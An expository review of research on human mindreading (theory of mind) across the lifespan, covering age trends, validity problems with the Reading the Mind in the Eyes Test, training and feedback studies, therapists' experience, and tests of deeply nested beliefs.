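Children usually pass the false-belief task at about four or five. They can't answer second-order questions, such as what Maxi's mother thinks Maxi believes, until about eight, according to *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Valle, Massaro and colleagues, 2015). Mindreading skills appear in a fairly regular order. Children first understand that people can want different things, then that they can hold different opinions, and then that someone who hasn't seen a thing may not know about it. Next they understand false beliefs, then hidden feelings, and finally sarcasm. In collectivist cultures, children are more likely to learn about seeing and knowing before they learn that opinions differ, according to *A longitudinal study of theory of mind across the lifespan* (2025), so both upbringing and maturation seem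 to affect the order.

It is harder to draw a single curve of mindreading ability from age four to age eighty. A story that challenges a five-year-old is too easy for an adult, so researchers use harder tests with older people. An apparent difference between ages may therefore be a difference between tests. Most of the studies are also cross-sectional, meaning they compare people of different ages instead of following the same people as they age. If people in their sixties do worse than people in their twenties, they may have declined, or they may never have done as well, perhaps because they had less schooling.

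### Gains in adolescence and the early twenties

Valle and colleagues wrote a false-belief story hard enough to challenge teenagers, in which three brothers don't all know that an object has been moved. They tested 110 Italians: 47 fourteen-year-olds, 43 seventeen-year-olds and 20 university students in their early twenties. Participants answered third-order questions, about what one brother thinks another thinks the third thinks, and explained their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1.5, the fourteen-year-olds averaged 0.36, the seventeen-year-olds 0.29 and the students 0.74. The students still had higher total scores on the task after the researchers adjusted for working memory and language comprehension.

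The same people did much better on the Imposing Memory Task, a set of stories with questions about what the characters think and want. They answered 84 per cent of its third-order questions correctly, although guessing between the two options would score 50 per cent. Age made no difference on this task after the same adjustments. Valle and colleagues suggest that predicting what a character will do is harder than recognising a correct description of his thoughts. That may be right, but the result rests on one story and 20 adults, all from a university, who might have outscored the teenagers for reasons other than age. The students earned only about half marks on the story, so much higher scores were possible.

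Knowing what someone else can see is different from remembering to use that knowledge. Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore (2010), in *Online usage of theory of mind continues to develop in late adolescence*, tested how well 177 girls and women aged 7 to 27 used such knowledge. Participants moved objects on a set of shelves as instructed by a "director" who could see only some of the objects. If the director asked for the top truck and the highest truck was hidden from him, the participant was supposed to move the highest one the director could see. In a control condition, participants only had to ignore objects in slots with a grey background.

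Accuracy improved at a similar rate in both conditions until the mid-teens. Participants aged 14 to 17 then matched the adults at ignoring the grey slots, but made more errors than the adults when they had to take the director's view. Adults make these errors too. In earlier research described in *Social cognition during adolescence* (Dumontheil, 2019), 23 per cent of participants' first reaches were for an object the director couldn't see. They presumably understood he couldn't see it, so their scores probably understate how well they could have done if they had taken more care.

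Meinhardt-Injac, Daum and Meinhardt (2020), in *Theory of mind development from adolescence to adulthood*, asked whether mindreading improves in its own right between adolescence and adulthood or only because people get better at thinking in general. They gave two tests to 267 people aged 11 to 25 at the University of Mainz. In one, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people chose a word to describe a pair of eyes. The other used stories in which someone commits a faux pas, such as criticising a vase without realising that the host chose it. They also measured vocabulary, abstract reasoning and the ability to ignore a distracting picture.

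Scores on the faux pas stories rose with age about as much as these general abilities would predict. Scores on the Eyes test rose by 0.07 standard deviations a year beyond that prediction, which adds up to about one standard deviation between ages 11 and 25. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) The two tests were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.25 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With age held constant, the correlation fell to 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. If the tests measure such different things, there may be no single age at which "mindreading" levels off. The analysis fitted a straight line to the scores, so it could not show where growth ends.

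Alex Desatnik and colleagues found gains over a similar period using a questionnaire that asked 432 people aged 14 to 30, from two schools and two universities, how well they reflect on their own and other people's mental states. Women over 20 scored 1.07 standard deviations higher than girls of 17 and 18, and for men the gap was 0.6, according to Medical Xpress' *Young people gradually learn to reflect on mental states* (2023). But a questionnaire records what people believe about themselves, and a student may become more confident about understanding her friends without understanding them any better. Also, the people who go to university are not a random sample of those who were at school.

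### The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

The Eyes test supplies much of the evidence about adults, so its faults affect what can be concluded about them. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,500 studies have used the test. It has 36 black-and-white photographs, each with four words to choose from, such as "insisting", "tentative", "serious" or "cautious".

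The photographs came from magazines, and the answer key does not depend on what the people in them were feeling. The developers chose the words, tried them on a small panel of judges, and then gave 40 candidate photographs to 225 people. They kept a photograph if at least half of these people chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose any one wrong word. A photograph could therefore enter the test even if nearly half the respondents disagreed with its key. In one study in China, more than 60 per cent of participants chose the same word for one photograph, which the original key marked wrong, and fewer than 30 per cent chose the intended word, so the researchers changed the key.

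Higgins and colleagues also questioned whether the 36 answers together measure anything. If the answers all depend on a single ability, people who get one photograph right should be more likely to get the others right, in a pattern that one ability can explain. They looked for this pattern in nine datasets of 558 to 9,267 people each and found no good fit in any of them. A model with separate abilities for positive, negative and neutral expressions also fitted poorly. An earlier review of 1,461 studies found that only 37 per cent reported any of six kinds of evidence that the scores are valid.

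Some evidence supports the test. Lee, Nam and Hur (2020), in *Development and validation of the Korean version of the Reading the Mind*, gave a Korean version to 200 young adults and found that the model with three abilities fitted well and that scores were stable over four weeks. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites a correlation of 0.49 between Eyes scores and the Short Story Task, another test of theory of mind, but also evidence that Eyes scores are strongly related to vocabulary. The score probably reflects a mixture of reading faces, knowing the words and agreeing with the majority. That mixture is still worth measuring, but a change with age could come from any part of it. The same doubt applies to a language model's score.

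### Middle age and old age

One of the largest studies of age differences suggested that the plateau comes late. Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine tested 21,926 visitors to the website TestMyBrain.org, aged 10 to 71, on vocabulary, memory and the Eyes test, according to Pacific Standard's *At What Age Does Your Brain Peak?*. *Cognitive abilities across the lifespan* (Bownds, 2015) reports that the abilities peaked at different times, and that emotion perception kept improving into later ages than the others. MIT quoted Hartshorne as saying that there is probably no one age at which people are at their peak on most things.

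Kynast, Quinque and colleagues (2020), in *Mindreading From the Eyes Declines With Aging*, used the same test and found a decline with age. Their 1,603 participants, aged 19 to 79, came from a random sample of Leipzig residents. Accuracy fell by about 0.21 percentage points per year of age. Over sixty years that comes to about 12 points, or four or five photographs out of 36. The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for vocabulary, memory and attention, and when they left out people with neurological or psychiatric disorders.

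Differences in recruitment may explain much of the conflict between the two studies. A sixty-five-year-old who takes mental tests on a website for fun is probably sharper than most people that age, and a random sample of residents has less of this bias. But Kynast and colleagues assumed that scores change with age in a straight line, and their participants were 60 years old on average. Their result is good evidence of lower scores in old age, but it doesn't show that people start to decline at 20.

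Average scores may instead stay fairly level until about 60. *A multidimensional normative framework for fine-grained social cognition assessment with the BCS* (Trognon, Koïdé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier team's test results from healthy French-speaking adults. On the Eyes test, those under 60 averaged 21.3 out of 36, with no significant differences among their age groups, and those over 60 averaged 18.9. But only 22 of the 175 participants were over 60.

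Older adults do worse on other tests too. A 2013 meta-analysis by Henry and colleagues covered stories, videos, false beliefs, faux pas and the Eyes test. According to Kynast and colleagues' summary, older adults did moderately worse than younger ones overall, and the type of task made no detectable difference. In other research, the content does seem to matter. *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* compared four age groups on stories about lies, irony and persuasion. Younger adults understood irony better than both children and older adults, but the groups did not differ significantly on white lies.

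All of these studies compared different people, but *A longitudinal study of theory of mind across the lifespan* followed the same people through three rounds of testing, about two years apart. It used the Sandbox task, which scores false-belief reasoning by distance rather than as right or wrong. Suppose someone buries a toy dog 20 centimetres along a box of pellets while its owner watches. The owner leaves, and someone else moves the dog to 60 centimetres. A participant points to 28 when asked where the owner will look, and to 23 when asked where the dog was at first. Her answers are off by 8 and 3 centimetres towards the new place. The difference of 5 centimetres is her egocentric bias, the extent to which her own knowledge distorts her judgement of what the owner believes.

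Among 187 people aged 3 to 80, the only significant difference between age groups was a larger bias in children aged 6 to 9 than in adults under 65. This difference disappeared when the researchers used a method that gives less weight to extreme scores. On the Eyes test, which 121 people took three times, children aged 6 to 9 scored more than a standard deviation below adults in the first round, but no age groups differed significantly in the later rounds. The researchers concluded that mindreading is largely stable after childhood.

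The evidence for stability is weak. Only 26 people over 65 completed the Sandbox task and only 15 the Eyes test, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not have detected small or even medium-sized differences involving this group. Of the 696 people who took the Sandbox task at least once, 509 did not complete three rounds, and those who were declining may have been more likely to drop out. Children aged 3 to 5 also did not differ significantly from adults, which is odd because many children of that age fail the ordinary false-belief task. Either the data were too noisy to reveal the difference, or the Sandbox task measures something other than what children learn at that age.

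Researchers also disagree about what declines in old age. Cho and Cohen (2019), in *Explaining age-related decline in theory of mind*, used tasks that place few demands on executive function, the abilities people use to control attention and suppress automatic responses. On these tasks older adults tracked beliefs as well as younger adults did, although their executive function had declined. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning* reports that other researchers have found a decline mainly on second-order tasks, and not on simpler first-order ones. Both results suggest that processing capacity limits older people before their understanding of minds does.

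This explanation fits stories about nested beliefs better than it fits photographs. Raimo, Cropano and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive and Affective Theory of Mind across Adulthood*, tested 238 adults aged 18 to 80. Performance at judging feelings declined with age on visual tasks but held up fairly well on verbal ones. Older people may therefore have trouble recognizing a feeling from a face but remain good at working out what someone would feel in a given situation. In everyday life, they could often use the situation to make up for what they miss in the face.

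### Tests that adults find too easy

The French data also show that many standard tests can reveal little about healthy adults. Trognon and colleagues analysed the answers of 129 people aged 20 to 69 to questions about short stories, some involving first-order or second-order beliefs and some involving a faux pas. The final column of the table shows how many standard deviations the average score is below the maximum.

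| Test | Maximum | Average | Standard deviation | Room above the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order beliefs | 10 | 9.26 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| Second-order beliefs | 7 | 6.10 | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| Faux pas | 14 | 12.88 | 1.18 | 0.9 |
| All three together | 31 | 28.24 | 1.98 | 1.4 |
| Eyes test, adults under 60 | 36 | 21.25 | 3.12 | 4.7 |

All 129 people noticed every faux pas. Some of the other questions only checked whether the listener remembered the story, which raised the scores further. The tests suit their purpose, because a neurologist checking whether a stroke has damaged someone's theory of mind needs a test that healthy people pass. But the flat scores between 20 and 69 don't show that mindreading stays the same over those years, because a person who became much more perceptive at 45 could hardly have scored higher.

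Hardly anyone comes close to full marks on the Eyes test, but *A longitudinal study of theory of mind across the lifespan* cites an analysis by Black (2019) which found that the test does little to distinguish people of average ability from people of high ability. Both findings could be true if good mindreaders lose marks mostly on photographs where the answer marked correct is doubtful. Greater skill would then not raise their scores, even though the scale has plenty of room at the top.

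The Sandbox task measures errors in centimetres, so it can separate large errors from small ones. But the best possible score is a bias of zero, which anyone who is never misled by her own knowledge will get. To find out whether some adults are much better at mindreading than others, researchers need harder questions with answers they can trust. Deeply nested stories provide these, but they test only one kind of difficulty.

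### What a flat average can mean

A plateau may be only a ceiling effect, as it could be with the French stories. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* reports the same problem with a memory test. Its model estimated that memory for events peaks at age 28, but so many people reached the top of the test that the paper advises caution about the shape of the curve.

A plateau can also appear because people stop learning. Teenagers and students keep meeting new classmates, teachers, flatmates and partners, and often find out quickly when they have misjudged someone, whereas many adults spend decades with the same few people. Research on general mental abilities makes this plausible. In *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?*, performance peaked at 17 among people who left education after high school and at 22 among those with a bachelor's degree,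 close to the usual ages of graduation. The two groups may have differed in ways besides education, and none of the tests measured mindreading. Still, if new experience drives improvement, adults who move to another country or start working with the public should keep improving after their peers have stopped.

Finally, people may really have reached the limit of what they can do. In that case the average should stay flat even on a hard test with a sound answer key, taken by adults who are trying their best and still have plenty to learn from. No study of age differences meets all these conditions. The French Eyes scores perhaps come closest, because they were level before age 60 and well below the maximum, but doubts about the answer key make it hard to say why they weren't higher. Dumontheil and colleagues' task has a sound key, since the director either can or cannot see a truck. Adults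 still made errors on it, but those errors look more like lapses than a limit on understanding.

A flat average can also hide individual gains and losses. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* pooled data on the general mental abilities of 14,389 adults and found that the average declined, but individual paths varied widely around it. Mindreading may well vary in the same way, but researchers have followed too few adults for too short a time to know. The 2025 longitudinal study followed each person for only about four years.

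### How adults differ

Some adults do consistently better than others on the Eyes test. The reliability of scores across two occasions is measured on a scale from 0, where the first score doesn't help predict the second, to 1, where everyone keeps exactly the same position. *Do Adults with High Functioning Autism or Asperger Syndrome Differ in Empathy* reports a reliability of 0.65 for the test, and *The relationship between subconstructs of empathy and general cognitive ability* reports 0.83. So roughly two-thirds to five-sixths of the variation between people is stable, and the rest comes from guessing, mood and other chance factors.

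Age, vocabulary and gender together explained only 16 per cent of the variation in scores in Leipzig. If the reliability figures apply there too, chance would explain another 17 to 35 per cent. The remaining variation, about half to two-thirds of the total, would reflect other stable differences between people. These might include skill at reading faces, years of experience with people, or a tendency to see faces the way most people do.

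It is less clear that someone good at one kind of mindreading is good at others. The correlation of 0.49 between the Eyes test and the Short Story Task is fairly high for two such different tests. The much weaker correlation with faux pas stories in the Mainz study is evidence against this, though a test that many people find easy will show weak correlations because their scores differ little. People who excel at every kind of mindreading may be much rarer than people who excel at a single test.

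A study's best score also depends on how many people took part. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 people will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,600 about 3.4. Some of that lead is luck, so if the test has a reliability of 0.65, someone who scores 3.4 standard deviations above the average can expect to score about 2.2 above it the next time. Researchers who wanted to find the best human mindreaders would therefore have to test many people and retest the top scorers. They could not use the French stories about beliefs and faux pas, because a perfect score on those is only 1.4 standard deviations above the average.

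## Studies of training and professional experience

Training studies can help show whether average mindreading scores level off because adults reach a limit or because they stop learning. Good training should help adults who have only stopped learning but do little for those at a hard limit.

People usually do better the second time they take a test, even without training, so a trial needs a control group who take the tests without being trained. Ideally, another group trains equally hard at something else, because people who have spent months on a course may also try harder when its organisers test them.

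### Nine months of mental training

*Differential benefits of mental training types* (Trautwein, Kanske and colleagues, 2020) reports on 332 healthy adults aged 20 to 55 in ReSource, a large German project with three courses of three months each. One course trained attention through breathing exercises and similar practices, another trained compassion, and the third, Perspective, trained people to see situations from other points of view. Two groups of about 80 people took all three courses, with compassion and Perspective in opposite orders so that each group could serve as a comparison for the other. A third group took only the compassion course, and 90 people took the tests without any course.

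The Perspective course began with a three-day retreat and continued with weekly classes and practice at home. Its main partner exercise used "inner parts", which are patterns of thinking and feeling that take over in certain situations. The speaker described an event from the day before as one of her inner parts, such as her anxious side, would have experienced it. The listener tried to work out which part was speaking and what it wanted and believed.

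To test mindreading, the researchers showed participants 15-second videos of people talking about their lives. Participants then answered multiple-choice questions, some about what the speaker thought or intended and others that required only reasoning about the facts. After the Perspective course, the two groups that took it had improved on the questions about mental states by 0.31 and 0.23 standard deviations more than the untrained controls. Gains of this size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

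On the main measure, which combined speed and accuracy, the improvement was significantly larger than after the compassion course, but not significantly larger than among the untrained controls. Scores on the factual questions did not rise, so the improvement probably did not come just from quicker thinking or more eagerness to do well. Trautwein and colleagues call the evidence limited, and suggest that even a trial of this size was too small to detect such a small effect reliably.

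Two further findings make it less likely that the gains were only noise. Valk, Bernhardt and colleagues (2017) report in *Structural plasticity of the social brain* that changes in participants' brain structure correlated with their individual gains in perspective-taking. *Know Thy Selves* reports that participants who identified more inner parts in themselves also improved more at understanding others. This could mean that self-knowledge helps, or that the most diligent participants did better at both.

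The gain seems to have carried over from practice with a partner to strangers on a screen. It is unclear how long the gain lasted, because the researchers measured it in the last five weeks of each course, while people were still practising. The participants were also no older than 55, so the results cannot show whether training would offset the lower scores found in old age. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* reports a later trial that delivered partner exercises and mindfulness training through an app and used the same video test. Neither kind of training improved theory of mind. The partner exercises focused on emotions, and people may improve only at what they practise.

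### Practice with the right answers

Studies of training in emotion recognition have found clearer gains. *The Effectiveness of Training to Improve Person Perception Accuracy* (2012) pooled trials with adults without a clinical condition and found that training made their judgements of other people more accurate. The method of training mattered more than its length.

*Training Emotion Recognition Accuracy* describes an experiment in which undergraduates learned to recognise patients' emotions through greater awareness of the skill, instruction, practice, practice with feedback, or all of these combined. Practice alone, practice with feedback and the combination all raised accuracy, and practice with feedback on a computer was the most effective component. Evidence from broader programmes is less decisive. Across the 18 trials in *The Efficacy of Empathy Training*, programmes that combined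 instruction, demonstration, practice and feedback had larger effects than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Döllinger, Letellier and colleagues (2023), in *Trainee psychotherapists’ emotion recognition accuracy during 1.5 years of psychotherapy education*, tested trainees in Sweden before and after a year and a half of theoretical and practical education. The trainees became no better at recognising emotions from faces, voices and bodies, or from very brief facial expressions. Computer exercises in the same skills did improve accuracy in a randomised trial of 68 trainees, also in Sweden, which Döllinger, Högman and colleagues (2023) report in *Trainee psychotherapists’ emotion recognition accuracy improves after training*.

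The trainees in the first study were therefore probably not at their limit. Eighteen months of learning to help people in distress had not taught them to name a brief facial expression. The computer exercises had an advantage because they closely resembled the tests. Recognising an expression is only a small part of understanding a patient, who may smile while describing something terrible.

Some gains from training carry over to other tests. *Social cognition training improves recognition of distinct facial emotions* reports a trial in which 55 healthy adults spent 10.5 hours over two to three weeks on either social-cognition training or ordinary computer games. The training improved recognition of facial emotions on a separate, standard test. Effects on everyday life are harder to establish. *A Registered Report on transfer effects of emotion recognition training*, by Sommer, Sokhn and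 colleagues, sets out a plan to test whether training also changes what healthy adults look at and how strongly they react to emotions.

In a study of 101 people, Reed, Suddell and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the effectiveness of online emotion recognition training in healthy volunteers*, found no clear improvement after one session of training on four emotions. Reed, Bastiani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the effectiveness of multi-session online emotion recognition training in autistic adults*, tested a longer course with 184 people. Those who received the real training were more accurate by the fourth session, two weeks after they began. The longer course may explain the different result, or the autistic participants may have had more room to improve.

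People may also gain most from training where they have had least experience. An early study described in *Training Emotion Recognition Accuracy* told participants which emotion each photographed face was meant to show. They improved most on faces from a cultural group other than their own. The study had no control group, but the pattern fits the idea that training supplies experience people lack.

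All these trials compared group averages, which can rise even if the best performers don't improve. Training that raised everyone's score by 0.3 standard deviations would about double the number of people above the level that only the top 1 per cent had reached before, but training that helped only the weakest could raise the average by the same amount without changing the top scores. Researchers would have to train the top scorers to find out whether the best human mindreaders can improve.

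### Feedback from the target

Studies of empathic accuracy test how well people can work out what someone else is thinking, which is much harder than naming an emotion in a photograph. Researchers film two people talking, then show each of them the recording and ask them to stop it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling. Other people watch the recording and guess what the person who stopped it was thinking at each of those points.

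An early experiment used this method in a clinical setting. Viewers became more accurate as they saw more of a target, and they improved faster if they learned what the target had been thinking and feeling. For example, someone who watches a nervous client for half an hour may notice that he jokes when he is frightened. If the client's report confirms this, the viewer can use it to interpret his later jokes.

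However, the viewers may have learned only about that person. The next client may joke because he is bored, and viewers who apply what they learned from the first client will misread him. Better accuracy with a familiar target shows that people had lacked evidence about him, not that they had become better at reading people in general.

Barone and Hutchings (2005), in *Increasing empathic accuracy through practice and feedback in a clinical interviewing course*, tried to teach a more general skill. Throughout a semester, graduate psychology students watched short parts of therapy sessions, guessed what the client was thinking and feeling, and received feedback. Another group took the same tests without this practice. Both groups became better at inferring feelings, partly because the final test was easier, but the students who had practised inferred feelings more accurately on that test.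 The researchers do not report a similar advantage for thoughts.

These experiments are particularly informative because the correct answers came from the clients themselves and not from a panel of judges.

### Fiction, acting and other languages

Novels reveal what their characters are thinking, while real people usually keep their thoughts to themselves. A reader who takes a character's silence for pride may later learn that he was shy. If people improve at mindreading by finding out what others were really thinking, reading fiction should be good practice.

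In 2013 the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in *Science* that people did better on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test after reading short pieces of literary fiction. The result attracted wide attention, partly because the reading took so little time. Several other teams repeated the experiment with larger groups and did not find the benefit.

In *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition*, Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018) combined 53 results from 14 published and unpublished experimental studies. They found that reading fiction improved performance on tests of social cognition by about 0.15 standard deviations compared with reading nonfiction or not reading. That would move an average person ahead of about 56 per cent of people. The effect did not seem to come from a tendency to publish only successful experiments.

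This small average effect is compatible with the failed replications. An experiment needs about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, so one with a few hundred readers will often miss it. But an effect that small would be hard to notice in everyday life, and Dodell-Feder and Tamir recommend that researchers test whether it carries over to real social situations. They also call for more robust reading manipulations, since a few pages are a poor substitute for years of reading.

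Another weakness of fiction as training is that the author invents the correct answers. A reader of crime novels might become very good at guessing what fictional murderers want but learn little about what real murderers want. *Cognitive effects of reading fiction*, a later meta-analysis, notes that researchers disagree about whether the beliefs people acquire from fiction are more likely to be right than wrong.

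Actors also spend a lot of time working out what characters want and feel. *The impact of acting training on emotion recognition and expression* (Chu, Chin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two skills that such training might improve: recognising emotions from what other people do, and expressing one's own. Audiences give actors plenty of feedback on expression, but an actor can learn to play jealousy convincingly without getting better at noticing it in other people.

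People who speak several languages have to keep track of what their listeners can understand, which might make them better at taking another point of view. The evidence is stronger for children than for adults. *Multilingualism and mentalizing abilities in adults* (Chung-Fat-Yim, Lo and Mar, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which bilingual children did slightly better than other children on tests of theory of mind, by 0.22 standard deviations. The advantage was larger after adjusting for the children's proficiency in the test language.

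Chung-Fat-Yim and colleagues combined 28 datasets of adults' scores on the Eyes test, covering 2,443 people before exclusions. People who spoke two languages scored lower than people who spoke one, and people who spoke more than two scored about the same as people who spoke one. This is hard to explain if each language adds to a general skill. In an earlier study they describe, 37 bilingual adults were more accurate than 41 monolinguals on a version of Dumontheil and colleagues' director-and-shelves task. Bilingual people may be more used to allowing for what someone else knows, even if they are no better at reading eyes. None of these studies assigned people to learn a language, so the groups may have differed for other reasons.

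### Psychotherapists' careers

Psychotherapists spend their working lives trying to understand other people. If ordinary experience were enough to raise adults above the plateau, therapists' results should improve over the years.

Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues followed 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at an American university's counselling centre for *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016). The records covered about 18 years, though the average therapist appeared in them for fewer than five. Before each session, patients completed a questionnaire about their distress, their relationships, and how they were coping with work or study. The centre assigned patients mainly according to which therapists had free appointments, so experienced therapists were unlikely to have received all the difficult cases.

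Therapy patients' scores improved by 0.94 standard deviations on average between their first and last questionnaires. This improvement fell by 0.012 for each additional year of a therapist's experience, which would amount to 0.12 over a decade. The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for the severity of patients' problems, the length of treatment and the therapist's age. Germer, Weyrich and colleagues repeated the analysis with other data in *Does practice really make perfect?* (2022), and their results largely suggest that experience and outcome are unrelated.

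About 39 per cent of the therapists in the original study had results that rose over time. Chance alone would produce a rising line for about half of them if nobody changed, so this doesn't mean that 39 per cent became better therapists. A separate analysis found that therapists' trends differed by more than chance would predict, but these differences explained very little of the variation in patients' outcomes.

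A patient's recovery is also a poor measure of mindreading, because it depends on the illness, the patient's circumstances and the treatment as well as on how well the therapist understands the patient. Differences between therapists accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in patients' improvement, so even a large gain in understanding might barely show. Goldberg and colleagues mention a study in which 23 trainees improved at using helping skills and formed better working relationships with patients, but the patients' symptoms improved no more than before.

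Experience did bring one small benefit at the counselling centre. As therapists gained experience, fewer of their patients left after only one or two sessions. Perhaps the therapists had learned to notice when a new patient was uneasy, or to explain the treatment better.

Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt they had developed professionally over their careers. They also mention research suggesting that therapists overestimate their effectiveness and often fail to recognise when a patient is getting worse. Someone who does not notice such mistakes can grow more confident for decades without becoming more accurate.

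### Why experience can teach so little

Psychotherapists can also face the shortage of feedback that Sotala described, according to a summary published by the Society of Clinical Psychology. Therapists at the counselling centre had some feedback, because they could see their patients' questionnaire scores at any time. But a score can show that a patient is more distressed than last week without showing why. If a therapist thought a patient was angry with his father when he was actually ashamed of himself, she would not learn of her mistake from the score.

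The type of feedback may therefore matter. Another 2016 study, by Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues, examined therapists who had a clearer system of informative feedback and suggested that therapists can improve with experience. The two groups of therapists worked in different places, so feedback may not be the only reason for the difference. Therapists would presumably learn most about mindreading from feedback on particular guesses, as the students in the interviewing course did.

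Learning even a simple rule about people takes many cases in which the truth becomes known. Suppose a nurse wants to know whether patients who go quiet before an operation are frightened or merely annoyed by the delay, and that 60 per cent are frightened. If she learned the truth about 100 of them, the proportion she observed would typically be within about five percentage points of 60 per cent, which is just enough to distinguish it from an even split. If only one quiet patient in twenty told her how they felt, she would need to meet 2,000 to get those 100 answers.

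Seeing more patients would not help a nurse judge how they feel if the ones who told her whether she was right were unusual. Annoyed patients may complain while frightened ones say that they are fine, and she would then grow more certain of the wrong answer each year. A customs officer has a similar problem, because she never hears about the lies she believed. Friends have it too, since it is often kinder to let a wrong guess pass than to correct it.

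Our own behaviour can also keep us from discovering a mistake. A manager who thinks a new colleague dislikes him may avoid her, and so never see her being friendly. If she notices and becomes distant, he will take that as proof he was right.

Some errors, such as reaching for an object that the director cannot see, come from bias rather than from not knowing the answer. *When (and how) Theory of Mind is useful?* (Baglio, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) summarises an argument by Susan Birch and colleagues that training would carry over to more situations if it focused on reducing such biases. That seems plausible, because a habit of asking what the other person knows would be useful with anyone, unlike a lesson about one client's jokes.

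The plateau in recognising emotions is probably due largely to a lack of practice and feedback. Ordinary adults have improved within weeks, so they had not already reached a hard limit. Inferring thoughts has proved harder to train. Three months of the Perspective course produced a small and uncertain gain, and the benefit of a semester of feedback from clients was clearer for inferring feelings than for inferring thoughts.

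This resistance could come from a real limit, but the training has been modest compared with what people need to become expert at other things. A chess player discovers thousands of mistakes over a career, while the students in the interviewing course had one semester of feedback. In a stronger trial, adults would practice for months on many different targets, learn each time what the target had reported, and be tested a year later on people they had never seen. If the best of them still stopped improving when better guesses were possible, that would be much stronger evidence of a human ceiling than the flat averages found in studies of age.

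## Experiments on beliefs about beliefs

People who claim that human mindreading has a limit usually don't say where it is, except in the case of nested beliefs. Several psychologists hold that most adults can keep track of about five mental states nested inside one another, and that few people get much further. Their count includes the mindreader's own state. Without it, the claimed limit is the fourth order, as in "Ann hopes that Ben believes that Carla wants Dan to think the party is off".

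### The Imposing Memory Task

The figure comes mainly from the Imposing Memory Task, the set of stories that Valle and colleagues gave to Italian teenagers and students. Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall introduced the task in 1998. It mixes questions about the characters' thoughts with questions about facts in the stories. According to the summary in Jones, Trott and Bergen's *Does reading words help you to read minds?* (2024), accuracy was 85 per cent on fourth-order questions and below 50 per cent on fifth-order ones. Participants still got over 90 per cent of the factual questions right, including long ones, so they hadn't just forgotten the story. When Stiller and Dunbar extended the test to the eighth order in 2007, the order at which people failed followed a bell curve with an average of four.

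If each question has two possible answers, guessing would get about half of them right. A score below half therefore suggests that some of the deepest questions misled people rather than just overloading them.

Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?*, cite studies in which people who scored higher on the task had larger social networks and more grey matter in brain areas associated with social ability. Street and colleagues mention a correlation between scores and the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and take it as a sign that processing power sets the limit. But these correlations don't show what causes what. Someone with many friends gets a lot of practice at following who thinks what about whom, and people who find others interesting may both make more friends and try harder on a long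 story about strangers.

### Success at the seventh order

The case for a limit at the fourth order depends on whether the test measures depth. In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) examined 50 of the test's questions about mental states, which Dunbar had sent them. Thirteen could be split into shallower thoughts. One concerned whether Simon imagined that Betty wanted to marry Edward, but that Edward wanted Susan, whom Jim would have liked to marry. The sentence mentions four mental states, but a participant can check it as three separate claims, none deeper than the second order.

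Seven questions had no answer in the story. In one case, Henry has given Sam false information and Sam suspects a trick. Participants had to judge whether Henry wanted to play a trick, but nothing in the story shows what he intended. Unanswerable questions like this make the deep questions too hard, while the first fault makes them too easy, so much of the drop after the fourth order may come from how the researchers wrote the questions.

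The faults also affect some of the evidence from brain scans. Researchers used the factual questions as a baseline to isolate the brain activity involved in thinking about minds. But the typical question about mental states had two embedded clauses, while the typical factual question had none. O'Grady and colleagues point out that the scans may therefore partly reflect the processing of more complex grammar.

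O'Grady and colleagues wrote four new stories with plots that reached the seventh order, and filmed each one twice, once acted out and once told by a narrator. After each story, 66 students at the University of Edinburgh watched pairs of short follow-up scenes and picked the one that fitted the story. In one pair, the scenes differed only in whether Stephen knew that Elaine knew that Bernard felt she hardly knew him. The students chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time, and their accuracy didn't noticeably fall with depth. They did about as well on questions about minds as on equally nested questions about other things, such as who owned what, although they became less confident as the questions about minds got deeper. The researchers compare this kind of mindreading to seeing, which is complicated to describe but easy to do.

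Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in writing with 117 students at the University of California, San Diego. They suspected that seeing two answers side by side made the questions too easy. If both answers mention that Elaine knows how Bernard feels, that part must be true, and the participant only has to remember whether Stephen knew about it. So they showed about half the students one statement at a time and asked whether it fitted the story. These students scored 81 per cent, against 85 per cent for those who saw pairs, and both groups did better than chance at all seven orders. Unlike in Edinburgh, accuracy on questions about minds declined with depth.

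### Answering without following the whole chain

Showing people one statement at a time does not rule out every way of answering correctly for the wrong reason. Wilson and colleagues noticed that people can often find the correct answer after following only part of the chain of beliefs.

In a story from an updated version of the Imposing Memory Task, Simon and Charlotte arrange a blind date for their friends Martin and Jane. Martin tells Simon it went well, but Jane tells Charlotte she disliked him. The question is what Simon believes Martin thinks Charlotte supposes Jane knows Simon thinks. The correct answer is that Martin and Jane had a lovely date. A participant who stops following the nested beliefs and considers only what Simon thinks will choose the same answer.

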